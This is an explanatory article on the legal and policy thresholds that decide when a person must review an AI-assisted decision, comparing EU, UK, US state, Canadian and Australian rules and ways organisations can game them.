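# Thresholds that trigger human review of AI-assisted decisions, and how they can be gamed

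## What is a review trigger, and why not review everything?

A review trigger is a condition that requires an organisation to have a person review a decision that an AI system made or helped to make. Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to sort job applicants, approve credit, suggest diagnoses and settle benefit claims. The laws and internal policies that govern these uses rarely require a person to check every decision. Instead, they set conditions, such as how much the AI contributed, how serious the outcome is for the person concerned, or how uncertain the model is. Decisions that don't meet the conditions can take effect without human review.

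### What it costs to check every case

Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), decided to have a person check every AI-drafted ruling instead of using a trigger. People who dispute a benefit decision can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. During the pandemic, weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The state turned to Google for software that compares the hearing transcript and case documents with the law and drafts a ruling. Under the plan described in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024), the referee signs the draft or, if they disagree with it, rewrites it, and the agency looks into the discrepancy.

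Without the software, a referee needs three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that more than 10,000 appeals were waiting in mid-2024. At three hours each, 10,000 appeals would take 30,000 hours, or nearly 18 years for one referee working 1,700 hours a year. The software needs five minutes per ruling, but a referee must then check the draft, and the agency has given quite different estimates of how long that takes. Its information chief, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that a referee could validate a draft in three to five minutes. A spokesperson later put the check at 10 to 30 minutes, in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Over 10,000 appeals, five-minute checks would take about 830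 hours and half-hour checks 5,000. A referee can settle the simplest appeals unaided in 10 minutes, so a 10-minute check saves no time on those.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency saves time only if the review is "very cursory". But the referee sat through the hearing and knows what the witnesses said, so a five-minute review by the referee is more useful than one by someone who has never seen the file. This argument is weaker for longer hearings, and some last five hours. These figures all seem to come from trials. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, credited the tool with cutting response times by up to 75%, but the later Nevada Independent article said the launch was still weeks away, after accuracy problems had delayed it.

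Dropping human review altogether is risky. Nevada's contract requires that state workers judge nine in ten of the software's rulings correct, so a system that just met the standard would get 1,000 of those 10,000 appeals wrong. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an automated system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, and some of them reported fines as high as $100,000.

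### The capacity argument

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem as a formula. Let V be the number of cases that need review in a given period, L the reviewer time that one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. An organisation can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C.

When the left side is larger, some cases go unreviewed or each case gets a less thorough review, so reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Naito cites research on patent examiners as evidence that reviews become less thorough. After a promotion that cuts the hours they may spend on each application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

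American unemployment agencies have more work than their budget covers, even without checking AI output. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fiscal Year 2026 State Workforce Agency Unemployment Insurance Resource Planning Targets* (2025) calculates 16,228 staff-years of work on claims, appeals and employer records from the minutes that states report spending on each task. The expected budget pays for 12,558, or 77%. The Department closed the gap by reducing the minutes it allows per task in most states. Any time for checking an AI system's proposals would have to come out of the same budget.

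In Naito's model, if load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays overload by only 2.6 years. But Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and had in mind places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easier. Benefit claims follow the economy and can fall again. Nevada reduced its 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, before the software had gone into use.

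So people can do everything, at least in an office of that size, but this causes delays. Four years after the pandemic began, about 1,500 of Nevada's pandemic-era appeals were still open. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports that 911,000 Americans were waiting for a first decision on a disability claim on 30 September 2026, and that such decisions took 185 days on average. If an AI system proposed an outcome on each of those claims, a half-hour check of every proposal would take some 455,000 hours, or about 270 staff-years, at an agency that has been losing staff. Purely human processes are also unreliable. Martin and colleagues note that nearly half of the denials in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, were either wrong or lacked proper notice in 2022. They conclude that safeguards should be in proportion to risk, because heavy procedure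 on every use of AI makes even harmless uses unaffordable.

A trigger rations reviewers' time. In 5,000 hours, reviewers could spend half an hour checking each of 10,000 appeals, or three hours fully reworking each of about 1,700. Whether the second option is better depends almost entirely on whether the trigger selects the right 1,700.

### Deployers, decisions and kinds of review

The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or inform decisions about people, here DETR. The *provider* is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) notes that, under the EU's rules, a public body that builds its own tool on a bought-in model can be both.

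An *AI-assisted decision* is one in which an AI output plays some part, whether or not a person formally decides. A *solely automated decision* is one with no meaningful human involvement, and a signature alone does not show that involvement was meaningful. *Meaningful human review* requires a reviewer who has the authority, time, training and information to change the outcome, and who uses them. Approving the output without examining the case is *rubber-stamping*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, observes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Nevada's rulings are AI-assisted on paper, and whether they remain so in practice depends on what referees do in those minutes.

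Review can happen before or after a decision takes effect. A Nevada referee signs before the claimant hears anything. The EDPS considers review at this stage the most consequential, since the reviewer can still prevent harm. Review afterwards can only repair the harm, and by then a claimant may have gone months without income.

Review can also happen by default or only when the affected person asks for it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a tool that gathers medical records for disability claims and summarises them for the human rater who decides. According to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, the department tracks errors in evidence-gathering only when a veteran appeals. It counted about 66,000 of these errors in fiscal 2021, just before the tool arrived, and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. The department denies that the tool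 is to blame and says that appeals of this kind have quadrupled since 2020. Its statistics do not separate human from automated mistakes, so the rise cannot be attributed to the software. But the share of reviewed decisions sent back for reconsideration also rose, from 23% to 35%, which more appeals alone would not explain. Many veterans never appeal, so errors of this kind in their files go uncounted.

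### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger has four parts: a measure, a threshold, a party that does the measuring, and a consequence when a case crosses the threshold. The main types differ mostly in what they measure. The thresholds in this table are invented examples for a benefits agency.

| Trigger | What it measures | A possible line | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement threshold | How much the AI contributed to the decision | Review unless a caseworker studied the file before seeing the AI's proposal | The agency, from its own account of how staff work |
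| Possible-severity trigger | The worst outcome the decision could have had for the person | Review every decision that could end a benefit, even if it renewed it | The agency, when it classifies types of decision |
| Actual-severity trigger | The outcome the person in fact received | Review every decision that ended or cut a benefit | The agency, when it records the outcome |
| Routing score | The model's own estimate of risk or uncertainty | Review every case that scores below 0.99 | The model, with a cut-off that the agency chose |

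Some rules are simpler still. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the software rank people and build a queue for human review but never reject anyone on its own. The test is yes-or-no rather than a point on a scale: whether the result is an *adverse outcome*, meaning a decision that denies, ends, reduces or restricts something the person sought or had. But much still depends on what counts as a rejection. If the aid runs out before the end of the queue, the person at the bottom gets nothing even though no one has formally rejected them.

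What happens when a case crosses the threshold needs as much care as the threshold itself. A rule might require a signature, a new decision based on the original file, or a halt until a person has looked at the case. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that detects a conflict between income records and what the claimant declared, and says the system should alert an operator and, where necessary, hand over the case. It also warns that software can register high uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers built in an explicit handover.

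The last column of the table shows a problem: in nearly every row, the deployer measures its own decisions. Rule-makers have mostly accepted this. Yorke read 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they expect testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds to providers and the bodies that use the systems. This makes some sense, because an agency knows its caseload better than a legislator does. But the agency also pays for each review. It can reduce the number of reviews without telling an outright lie by describing its workflow in favourable terms, filing an outcome under a milder heading or moving a cut-off. *Threshold gaming* means arranging decisions, labels or inputs so that a case does not meet the trigger while the effect on people stays the same.

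### Missing cases and flooding reviewers

A trigger can fail by missing cases that need review or by flooding reviewers with cases that don't. Both failures occurred in an experiment by Yorke, with no gaming involved. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups that differed in things like the instructions and whether the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied one hypothetical review rule to all eight set-ups: send any output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The share sent ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For 10,000 Nevada appeals with half-hour checks, those shares would mean 45 and 2,050 hours of work.

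In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and the unflagged ones were right 83.6% of the time, against 69.6% for the whole set. Reviewers would get about 430 outputs, of which some 240 were wrong and 190 were correct, while about 125 errors would go unreviewed. When the model reasoned step by step first, reviewers would get about 11 outputs, and roughly 370 errors would go unreviewed. Yorke cautions that in this second set-up the score may come from a point in the text before the final answer, so it may not reflect the model's confidence in that answer. The study involved no reviewers, and it tested topic labels rather than benefit decisions. Still, a deployer could truthfully have said "we review everything below 0.99" under all eight set-ups, including the one that would send reviewers only about 11 outputs.

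Misses are harder to notice than flooding because nobody reviews the cases below the threshold. A deployer finds them through complaints, which many people never make, or through a *random audit*, a review of cases chosen at random whether or not they met the trigger. Flooding is visible at once as a backlog. Martin and colleagues worry most about flooding. They describe a rule so broad that it treats a program that checks forms for blank entries as AI review and lets claimants opt out of it. If many did, the agency would have to run two systems side by side, and everyone's claim would take longer.

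Flooding also causes misses. Each needless case raises V in Naito's formula but leaves C unchanged, so the reviewer has less time for the case that did need attention and may approve it along with the rest.

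## How much must the AI contribute before a person has to review the decision?

The narrowest laws that use an AI-involvement threshold don't cover a decision if a person properly examined the case. The widest apply once the person deciding has seen an AI score, unless the deployer can show that the score made little difference.

One example shows how much these laws differ. An employer gets 400 applications for a job, and a software tool ranks them from strongest to weakest. A recruiter reads the top 40, hires one applicant and rejects the other 39. The remaining 360 get a rejection without anyone opening their files.

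The table lists five laws, roughly from the narrowest wording to the widest.

| Law | Words that set the threshold | Applies from | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | "solely" | 2018 | A ban with three exceptions, and human review on request where the deployer relies on consent or a contract |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | no "meaningful human involvement" | February 2026 | Information and human review on request, with tighter limits if the decision uses sensitive data |
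| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | "replace or substantially replace" | 1 January 2027 | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| California, SB 947 (discipline and dismissal only) | "solely"; "primarily relies" | 1 July 2027 | A ban on relying solely on the system, and human review if the employer primarily relies on it |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | 1 January 2027 | Notice, then an explanation and human review on request after an adverse outcome |

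Only SB 947 requires human review even when nobody asks for it. The other laws ban decisions with too little human input or attach duties to them. They can still lead to human review, either because the deployer gives a person a real part in the decision to stay outside the law, or because the affected person asks for a review afterwards.

### "Solely" in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU Court of Justice reads it as a ban that applies even if the person hasn't objected. A deployer may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the deployer relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest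 the result.

In joint guidance last revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities ruled out a literal reading of "solely", which would let a deployer avoid the rule by having an employee click once. They expect the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

In the example, the recruiter played some part in the 360 rejections by deciding how many files to read. But that choice was about workload and didn't depend on anything in an applicant's file. Only the tool's ranking separated applicant 40 from applicant 41. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects, so the ban very probably covers those rejections.

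The employer could reply that automated sifting was necessary to reach a contract with anyone. The 2018 guidance allows this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. It is hard to make with 400, because reading the other 360 files at three minutes each would take only 18 hours. Consent is also hard to rely on, because applicants who fear losing their chance if they refuse have hardly consented freely. Article 22 does not cover the 39 applicants whose files the recruiter read, if the recruiter could depart from the ranking and really considered doing so.

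### SCHUFA: when producing the score is the decision

Often one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of the data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

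If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 would have applied to neither the lender nor SCHUFA. The lender could have said its decision was not solely automated because a loan officer was involved. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, but SCHUFA claimed it was not a decision.

The Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21, because "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a probability about someone. The calculation was automated profiling, which Article 22 expressly mentions, and it had a significant effect, since the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the lender would have had to explain a score it didn't understand,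 while the agency that understood it would have had no such duty. The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

The Court set no figure for "strongly". It relied on a finding about how often a low score ended in refusal. An outsider can check that rate against records without having to trust a deployer's account of how carefully its staff think. But if a score is very accurate, a loan officer who examined every file independently would also agree with it nearly every time. A high rate of agreement is therefore good evidence of influence only when combined with evidence of what the officer looked at.

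If an outside vendor ranks the 400 applicants, the judgment could make the vendor responsible under Article 22 as well as the employer. The employer clearly draws strongly on the ranking when it rejects the 360 applicants below the top 40. Whether it also does so for the 39 rejected from the top 40 depends on whether the recruiter mostly followed the ranking. If the employer runs the tool itself, there is no gap in responsibility between two companies, and the only question is whether the recruiter's involvement was meaningful.

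The Court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, and that a bare formula would not be enough. The ruling left the threshold unchanged but made crossing it more burdensome for companies. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would instead relax the rules, letting a deployer rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. That would largely answer the objection that a person could feasibly do the 18 hours of reading.

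### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling. Ministers may specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

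This wording is close to how European authorities already read "solely", so the threshold has hardly moved. The rules for decisions that meet it have changed much more, because the Act generally lets organisations take solely automated decisions as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The older, stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or trade union membership.

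So the UK employer may let the ranking decide for the 360 applicants, and a person has to review a decision only if the applicant asks. But CVs often contain sensitive data. If the ranking draws on a line about a union post or a long illness, the employer needs explicit consent or a basis in law that few private employers would have. SCHUFA was decided after Brexit, so it doesn't bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

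### California's three-part test

California's privacy rules apply to technology that would "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The phrase suggests a wide test that would catch a tool doing most of the work, but the rules define it narrowly. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must

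- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A decision that fails any one of these comes under the rules. The recruiter in the example may well understand the ranking and have full authority to ignore it. But the recruiter rejected 360 applicants by looking only at the ranking, although each CV was available and clearly relevant, so those rejections come under the rules. The 39 rejections made after reading the files don't, if the recruiter really weighed the files. The same tool therefore falls inside and outside the rules in one hiring round, depending on how far down the list the recruiter read.

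People covered by the rules get a notice before the business uses the tool and, on request, an explanation of how it reached the output and what the business did with it. Normally they can also opt out of the automated process, unless the business instead offers an appeal to someone with the power to overturn the result. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* describes an exception for hiring. An employer need not offer the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer then owes no human appeal either. So the 360 applicants might get a notice and an explanation but never reach a person, even though theirs is about as clear a case of automated rejection as the rules could cover.

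The rules also leave out many employers. Zweifel-Keegan puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year. They cover a company with less revenue only if it handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such data.

### "Primarily relies": a dismissal case for SB 947

SB 947 doesn't apply to hiring, so suppose instead that a tool scores 400 warehouse workers and lists the 40 lowest for dismissal. One manager signs 40 letters straight from the list. A more careful manager opens the attendance and output records of all 40 and dismisses 38.

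The manager who signed from the list relied solely on the system, which SB 947 forbids. Whether the careful manager "primarily" relied on it is much harder to tell because the law doesn't define the term. If "primarily" refers to weight, the score would have to count for more than everything else in the file, and the manager could argue that the attendance records mattered most. If it refers to what prompted the decision, all 38 dismissals qualify, because the manager would never have opened those files without the list. Some of the other 360 workers may have had worse records that nobody checked. To be safe, an employer would have to arrange the review whenever a score prompted a dismissal.

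The outcome for this variant is more predictable under the other laws. In the EU, a signature on a list is unlikely to count as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached that conclusion in 2023 about several drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. California's privacy rules also cover dismissals, and the exception for hiring doesn't apply to them. A worker dismissed straight from the list could therefore claim an opt-out or an appeal from January 2027, six months before SB 947 applies.

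### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's threshold, set in *Senate Bill 26-189*, is the lowest of the five. The bill applies when an AI output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about jobs, housing, credit or insurance. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and must also affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

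*Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that the law still covers a tool when a person reviews its output. The firm adds that the output will nearly always be more than a trivial factor in the decision, because otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool. This is a good argument about most ranking software, but it is weaker for tools that an employer uses as a second opinion, because their output may only occasionally change a decision.

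The bill exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A related exemption covers decisions in which AI only organises information, but it does not apply if the system produces a ranking or score that materially influences the outcome. A tool that lists the 400 applicants alphabetically with a summary of each CV would probably be exempt, but one that ranks them by merit would probably not be, even if the employer described it as a way of organising applications.

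The bill left unclear whether a score materially influences a decision when the manager saw it, examined everything else as well and came to the same conclusion. It authorised the attorney general to address such cases with presumptions and examples. In August 2026, the attorney general's office put two answers out for comment in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

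Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It isn't trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial if it was not substantial, and it may be trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role.

Both standards came with the same presumption. An output would presumptively count as a material influence if it met three conditions:

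- it concerned the person in question,
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or it screened the information that the decision-maker saw, and
- it was consistent with the outcome.

To rebut this under Standard 1, a deployer needed evidence that the human judgement was independent of the output, such as a conclusion the manager recorded before seeing the score. It could also point to a fixed criterion that it had documented and applied consistently, such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, it only had to show that someone with authority and relevant expertise had analysed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

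The choice of standard made no difference for the 360 applicants, because nobody had looked at any other information about them and the employer would be covered under both. The dispute was therefore about the 39, whose files the recruiter read after seeing the ranking. Under Standard 1 the employer would struggle to show that the ranking had not influenced this reading, but under Standard 2 it would probably succeed.

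### What industry and consumer groups asked for

Business groups wanted a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's and urged the department to raise it. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that Standard 1 would cover almost any output that a person had seen and agreed with, even if they had reached their conclusion from separate evidence. The bill requires that the output affect the outcome, and a person's agreement with the output doesn't prove that it did.

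The Chamber is right about agreement, which is ambiguous for the same reason as a lender's agreement with an accurate credit score. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and only the employer has any. A rejected applicant can't know whether the recruiter read the file before or after seeing the ranking. Even the recruiter may not know how much the ranking affected the reading, which is why a judgement recorded beforehand is such useful evidence. But to form an independent view of all 400 applicants before seeing the ranking, the recruiter would have to read every file, and the tool would save no time.

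The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay instead asked for stronger rules. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), witnesses at the 26 October hearing were still divided over cases where the AI's output and an independent human review agree. Some wanted the test to depend on actual reliance on the AI, while others supported the presumption.

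### The rules Colorado adopted

By then the department had moved towards businesses' position on the standard but had kept the presumption. It revised the draft on 6 October after reading more than sixty comments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the chosen standard as closer to California's. The examples were still strict. In one, described in National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even though the manager interviews everyone and reads their files.

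In its comments on that draft, the Chamber again asked for a narrower presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also asked for either staged dates or at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations.

The department adopted its rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes wording under which the presumption applies if the output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The August drafts also required the output to match the decision. Now a mismatch is on the list of evidence that a deployer can offer in rebuttal. The rest of the list resembles Standard 2, with one addition. The person deciding must have analysed substantial information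 other than the AI output, with the necessary authority and expertise, and must have "had the time reasonably necessary" to do it.

In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

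Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, doubts that many hiring teams could produce such evidence today, because they have never recorded how recruiters decide, only how fast they work. If the recruiter in the example went through the top 40 files in 40 minutes, the employer would have to argue that a minute per file was enough to meet the requirement about time.

Hiding the ranking from the recruiter wouldn't help either. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), the rules also cover output that filters or narrows the information a decision-maker considers, and output used to decide without meaningful human involvement. A recruiter who received 40 files in random order, without scores, would still be choosing from a pool the tool had selected. The firm gives nearly the same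 example, in which software ranks several hundred applicants and a manager mainly interviews those with the highest scores.

So the Colorado employer has to notify all 400 applicants that it uses the tool, which it can do with a prominent notice on the application page. Each of the 360 gets a written explanation within 30 days. In an example from the department's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a tool picked 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the other 77 had likewise suffered an adverse outcome at that point, before anyone had been hired. The 39 also get the explanation unless the employer can show that the recruiter's reading was independent and thorough.

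### A wide threshold with a weak consequence

An applicant who has received the explanation can ask for a person to review the decision, and the employer must provide this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Staney reports that the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to complete the review, which must be done without AI. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors that affect what is reasonable, including the cost of the review, the potential harm to the person and the availability of qualified employees. A company that refuses must give specific evidence to support its refusal.

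Perhaps few people would ask for a review. If one in ten of the 360 did, and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would spend 12 hours on reviews, compared with 18 hours to read all 360 files at three minutes each. The review would also come late. Forty-five days after a request, the employer has very likely filled the job, so a reviewer who finds that applicant 73 was the best candidate can do little about it.

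How broadly a threshold is worded therefore indicates little about how much human review it produces. The EU has the narrowest wording, but its ban gives the employer a strong reason to have someone read the 360 files before rejecting anyone. Colorado's wording covers far more decisions but lets the employer send the rejections without anyone reading the files. In California, a similar applicant may have no way to get a human review.

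Colorado's bill lists essential government services and public benefits among the decisions it covers, but Mondaq reports that the department doesn't think the Act applies to state and local governments. Under that reading, a Colorado agency that drafted benefit rulings with AI, as Nevada's does, could choose whether to follow the rules.

### Adopted, but not yet enforceable

Colorado's rules were still not final in early December. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists the remaining steps: the attorney general issues a formal opinion on the rules, the department files the opinion and the rules with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. The Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

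Enforcement may start later. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court, in *xAI v. Weiser*. Under an order in that case, the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, or until 17 December if the count starts on 19 November, and it may decide not to file. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that such a promise doesn't bind the office later and that nobody has defined those terms.

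Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the order stops all enforcement for as long as it lasts. If a Colorado employer rejects an applicant in January without a person looking at the application, the applicant will have the right to an explanation and the right to request a review. If the employer ignores the request while the order is still in place, the Act gives the applicant no way to compel a review.

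## How serious must a decision be before a person has to review it?

Rules on AI-assisted decisions measure seriousness by the subject of the decision, the rating an organisation gives its own system, the outcome, or the harm to the particular person affected. A decision can be serious by one measure and trivial by another.

A company that manages 1,000 rented flats might use one AI tool to decide whose lease to renew, how large a deposit to charge and which repairs to do first. A tenant who loses a lease may lose a home. A larger deposit inconveniences some tenants and makes it harder for others to rent. The order of repairs matters little unless one is urgent, such as broken heating in January.

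### Lists of subjects

The simplest method is to list subjects and treat every decision on them as serious. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Each area contains specific uses, which for employment include filtering applications and deciding on promotions or dismissals.

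Under the Act, a system intended for a listed use is normally "high-risk", regardless of how much any single decision affects someone. Its provider must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign competent, trained staff to do so. The Act requires people to review each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

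Colorado's SB 26-189 has seven "covered domains": education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Zweifel-Keegan points out that California's privacy rules cover the same domains except insurance and government services. The flat company's renewals and deposits concern housing, which is on both lists. The EU list doesn't include private renting, so in the EU the tool would probably be high-risk only if it assessed tenants' creditworthiness, which is a listed use.

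Small differences in wording exclude whole groups of people. Colorado's employment domain covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, while California's also includes independent contracting, as Taft's *Reminder* (2026) notes. California's list therefore includes a ride-hailing app's decision to shut out a self-employed driver, but Colorado's may not. The Colorado General Assembly also dropped legal services from its list this year. Its 2024 law covered them, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Passes New Watershed AI Consumer Protection Bill* (2024), but SB 26-189 replaced that law before it took effect. Health care is still on the list, but organisations that fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt, including most hospitals and health insurers.

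SB 26-189 also excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as scheduling, customer service triage and administrative routing, provided that they don't materially influence access to a listed service. The repair queue probably falls under this exclusion, even for the tenant without heating. Another exclusion covers fraud prevention and is based on the technology's purpose, not on how much harm it can do. A false accusation of fraud can do more harm than most refusals, as Michigan's unemployment claimants found.

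### Ratings that organisations give themselves

Canada and Australia have government agencies rate each AI project before they launch it. The EU uses a list, but Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets providers exempt a listed system based on their own assessment.

| | Canada | Australia | EU, Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the rating | The federal department | An assessing officer in the agency | The provider |
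| Method | Adds up points from a questionnaire | Rates each of several risks | Compares the system with four kinds of exempt task |
| Who checks | Peer reviewers from Level II upwards; senior officials or ministers approve Levels III and IV | An approving officer | National authorities, which may request the assessment |
| Effect of a high rating | A person must take the final decision | A full assessment of the project | High-risk duties, including human oversight |

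Only Canada's rating directly determines whether a person must decide. Under the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives points for each answer. The questions cover the system and its data, how vulnerable the people concerned are, how long the effects on them would last and how easily the department could reverse them. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I, for brief and reversible effects, and up to 50% is Level II. Level III, up to 75%, is for effects that are hard to reverse, and Level IV is for irreversible ones. The system may decide by itself only at Levels I and II. The department must publish the result.

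Departments also earn points for precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias. If they earn at least 80% of the available points, they may deduct 15% from the risk score. A system with a risk score of 55% then falls to about 47%, which moves it from Level III to Level II, where it may refuse people without a human making the decision. Some precautions, such as a route of appeal, do reduce harm. But the lower score doesn't reduce the loss to a person whom the system wrongly refuses and who doesn't appeal.

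Adding up points also lets low scores on some questions offset a high score on the one that matters. A simple tool that ends disability benefits, using little data and a method anyone can follow, would score high for its effect on people but low on nearly everything else, so its total may stay under 50%.

In Australia, a single risk is enough. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, the assessing officer may recommend skipping the full assessment only if every risk is low. The difference is between a sum and a maximum:

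- Canada: a person must decide if total points ÷ maximum points > 50%.
- Australia: the agency must act if the highest single risk ≥ medium.

The Australian test would trigger a full assessment of the disability tool if the officer rated its effect on claimants honestly. But that assessment covers the project as a whole, so it wouldn't necessarily lead a person to review any claimant's file. Instead of a full assessment, the officer could change the project's scope or function until it rates low, or abandon it. A change of scope can make a project much safer, for instance if the agency lets the tool approve claims but not refuse them. It can also be little more than a new description. The main safeguard against that is the approving officer, who must confirm that the analysis supports the recommendation.

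The EU exemption is for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of something a person has already done,
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
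- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. This excludes a tool that scores tenants' creditworthiness, but one that only sorts their documents by type could qualify. These conditions mostly concern how much the AI contributes, like the involvement thresholds in Colorado and California, rather than how serious the decision is. A document sorter may qualify whether the documents belong to an asylum claim or an application for a small loan.

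Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider documents its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database and shows the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

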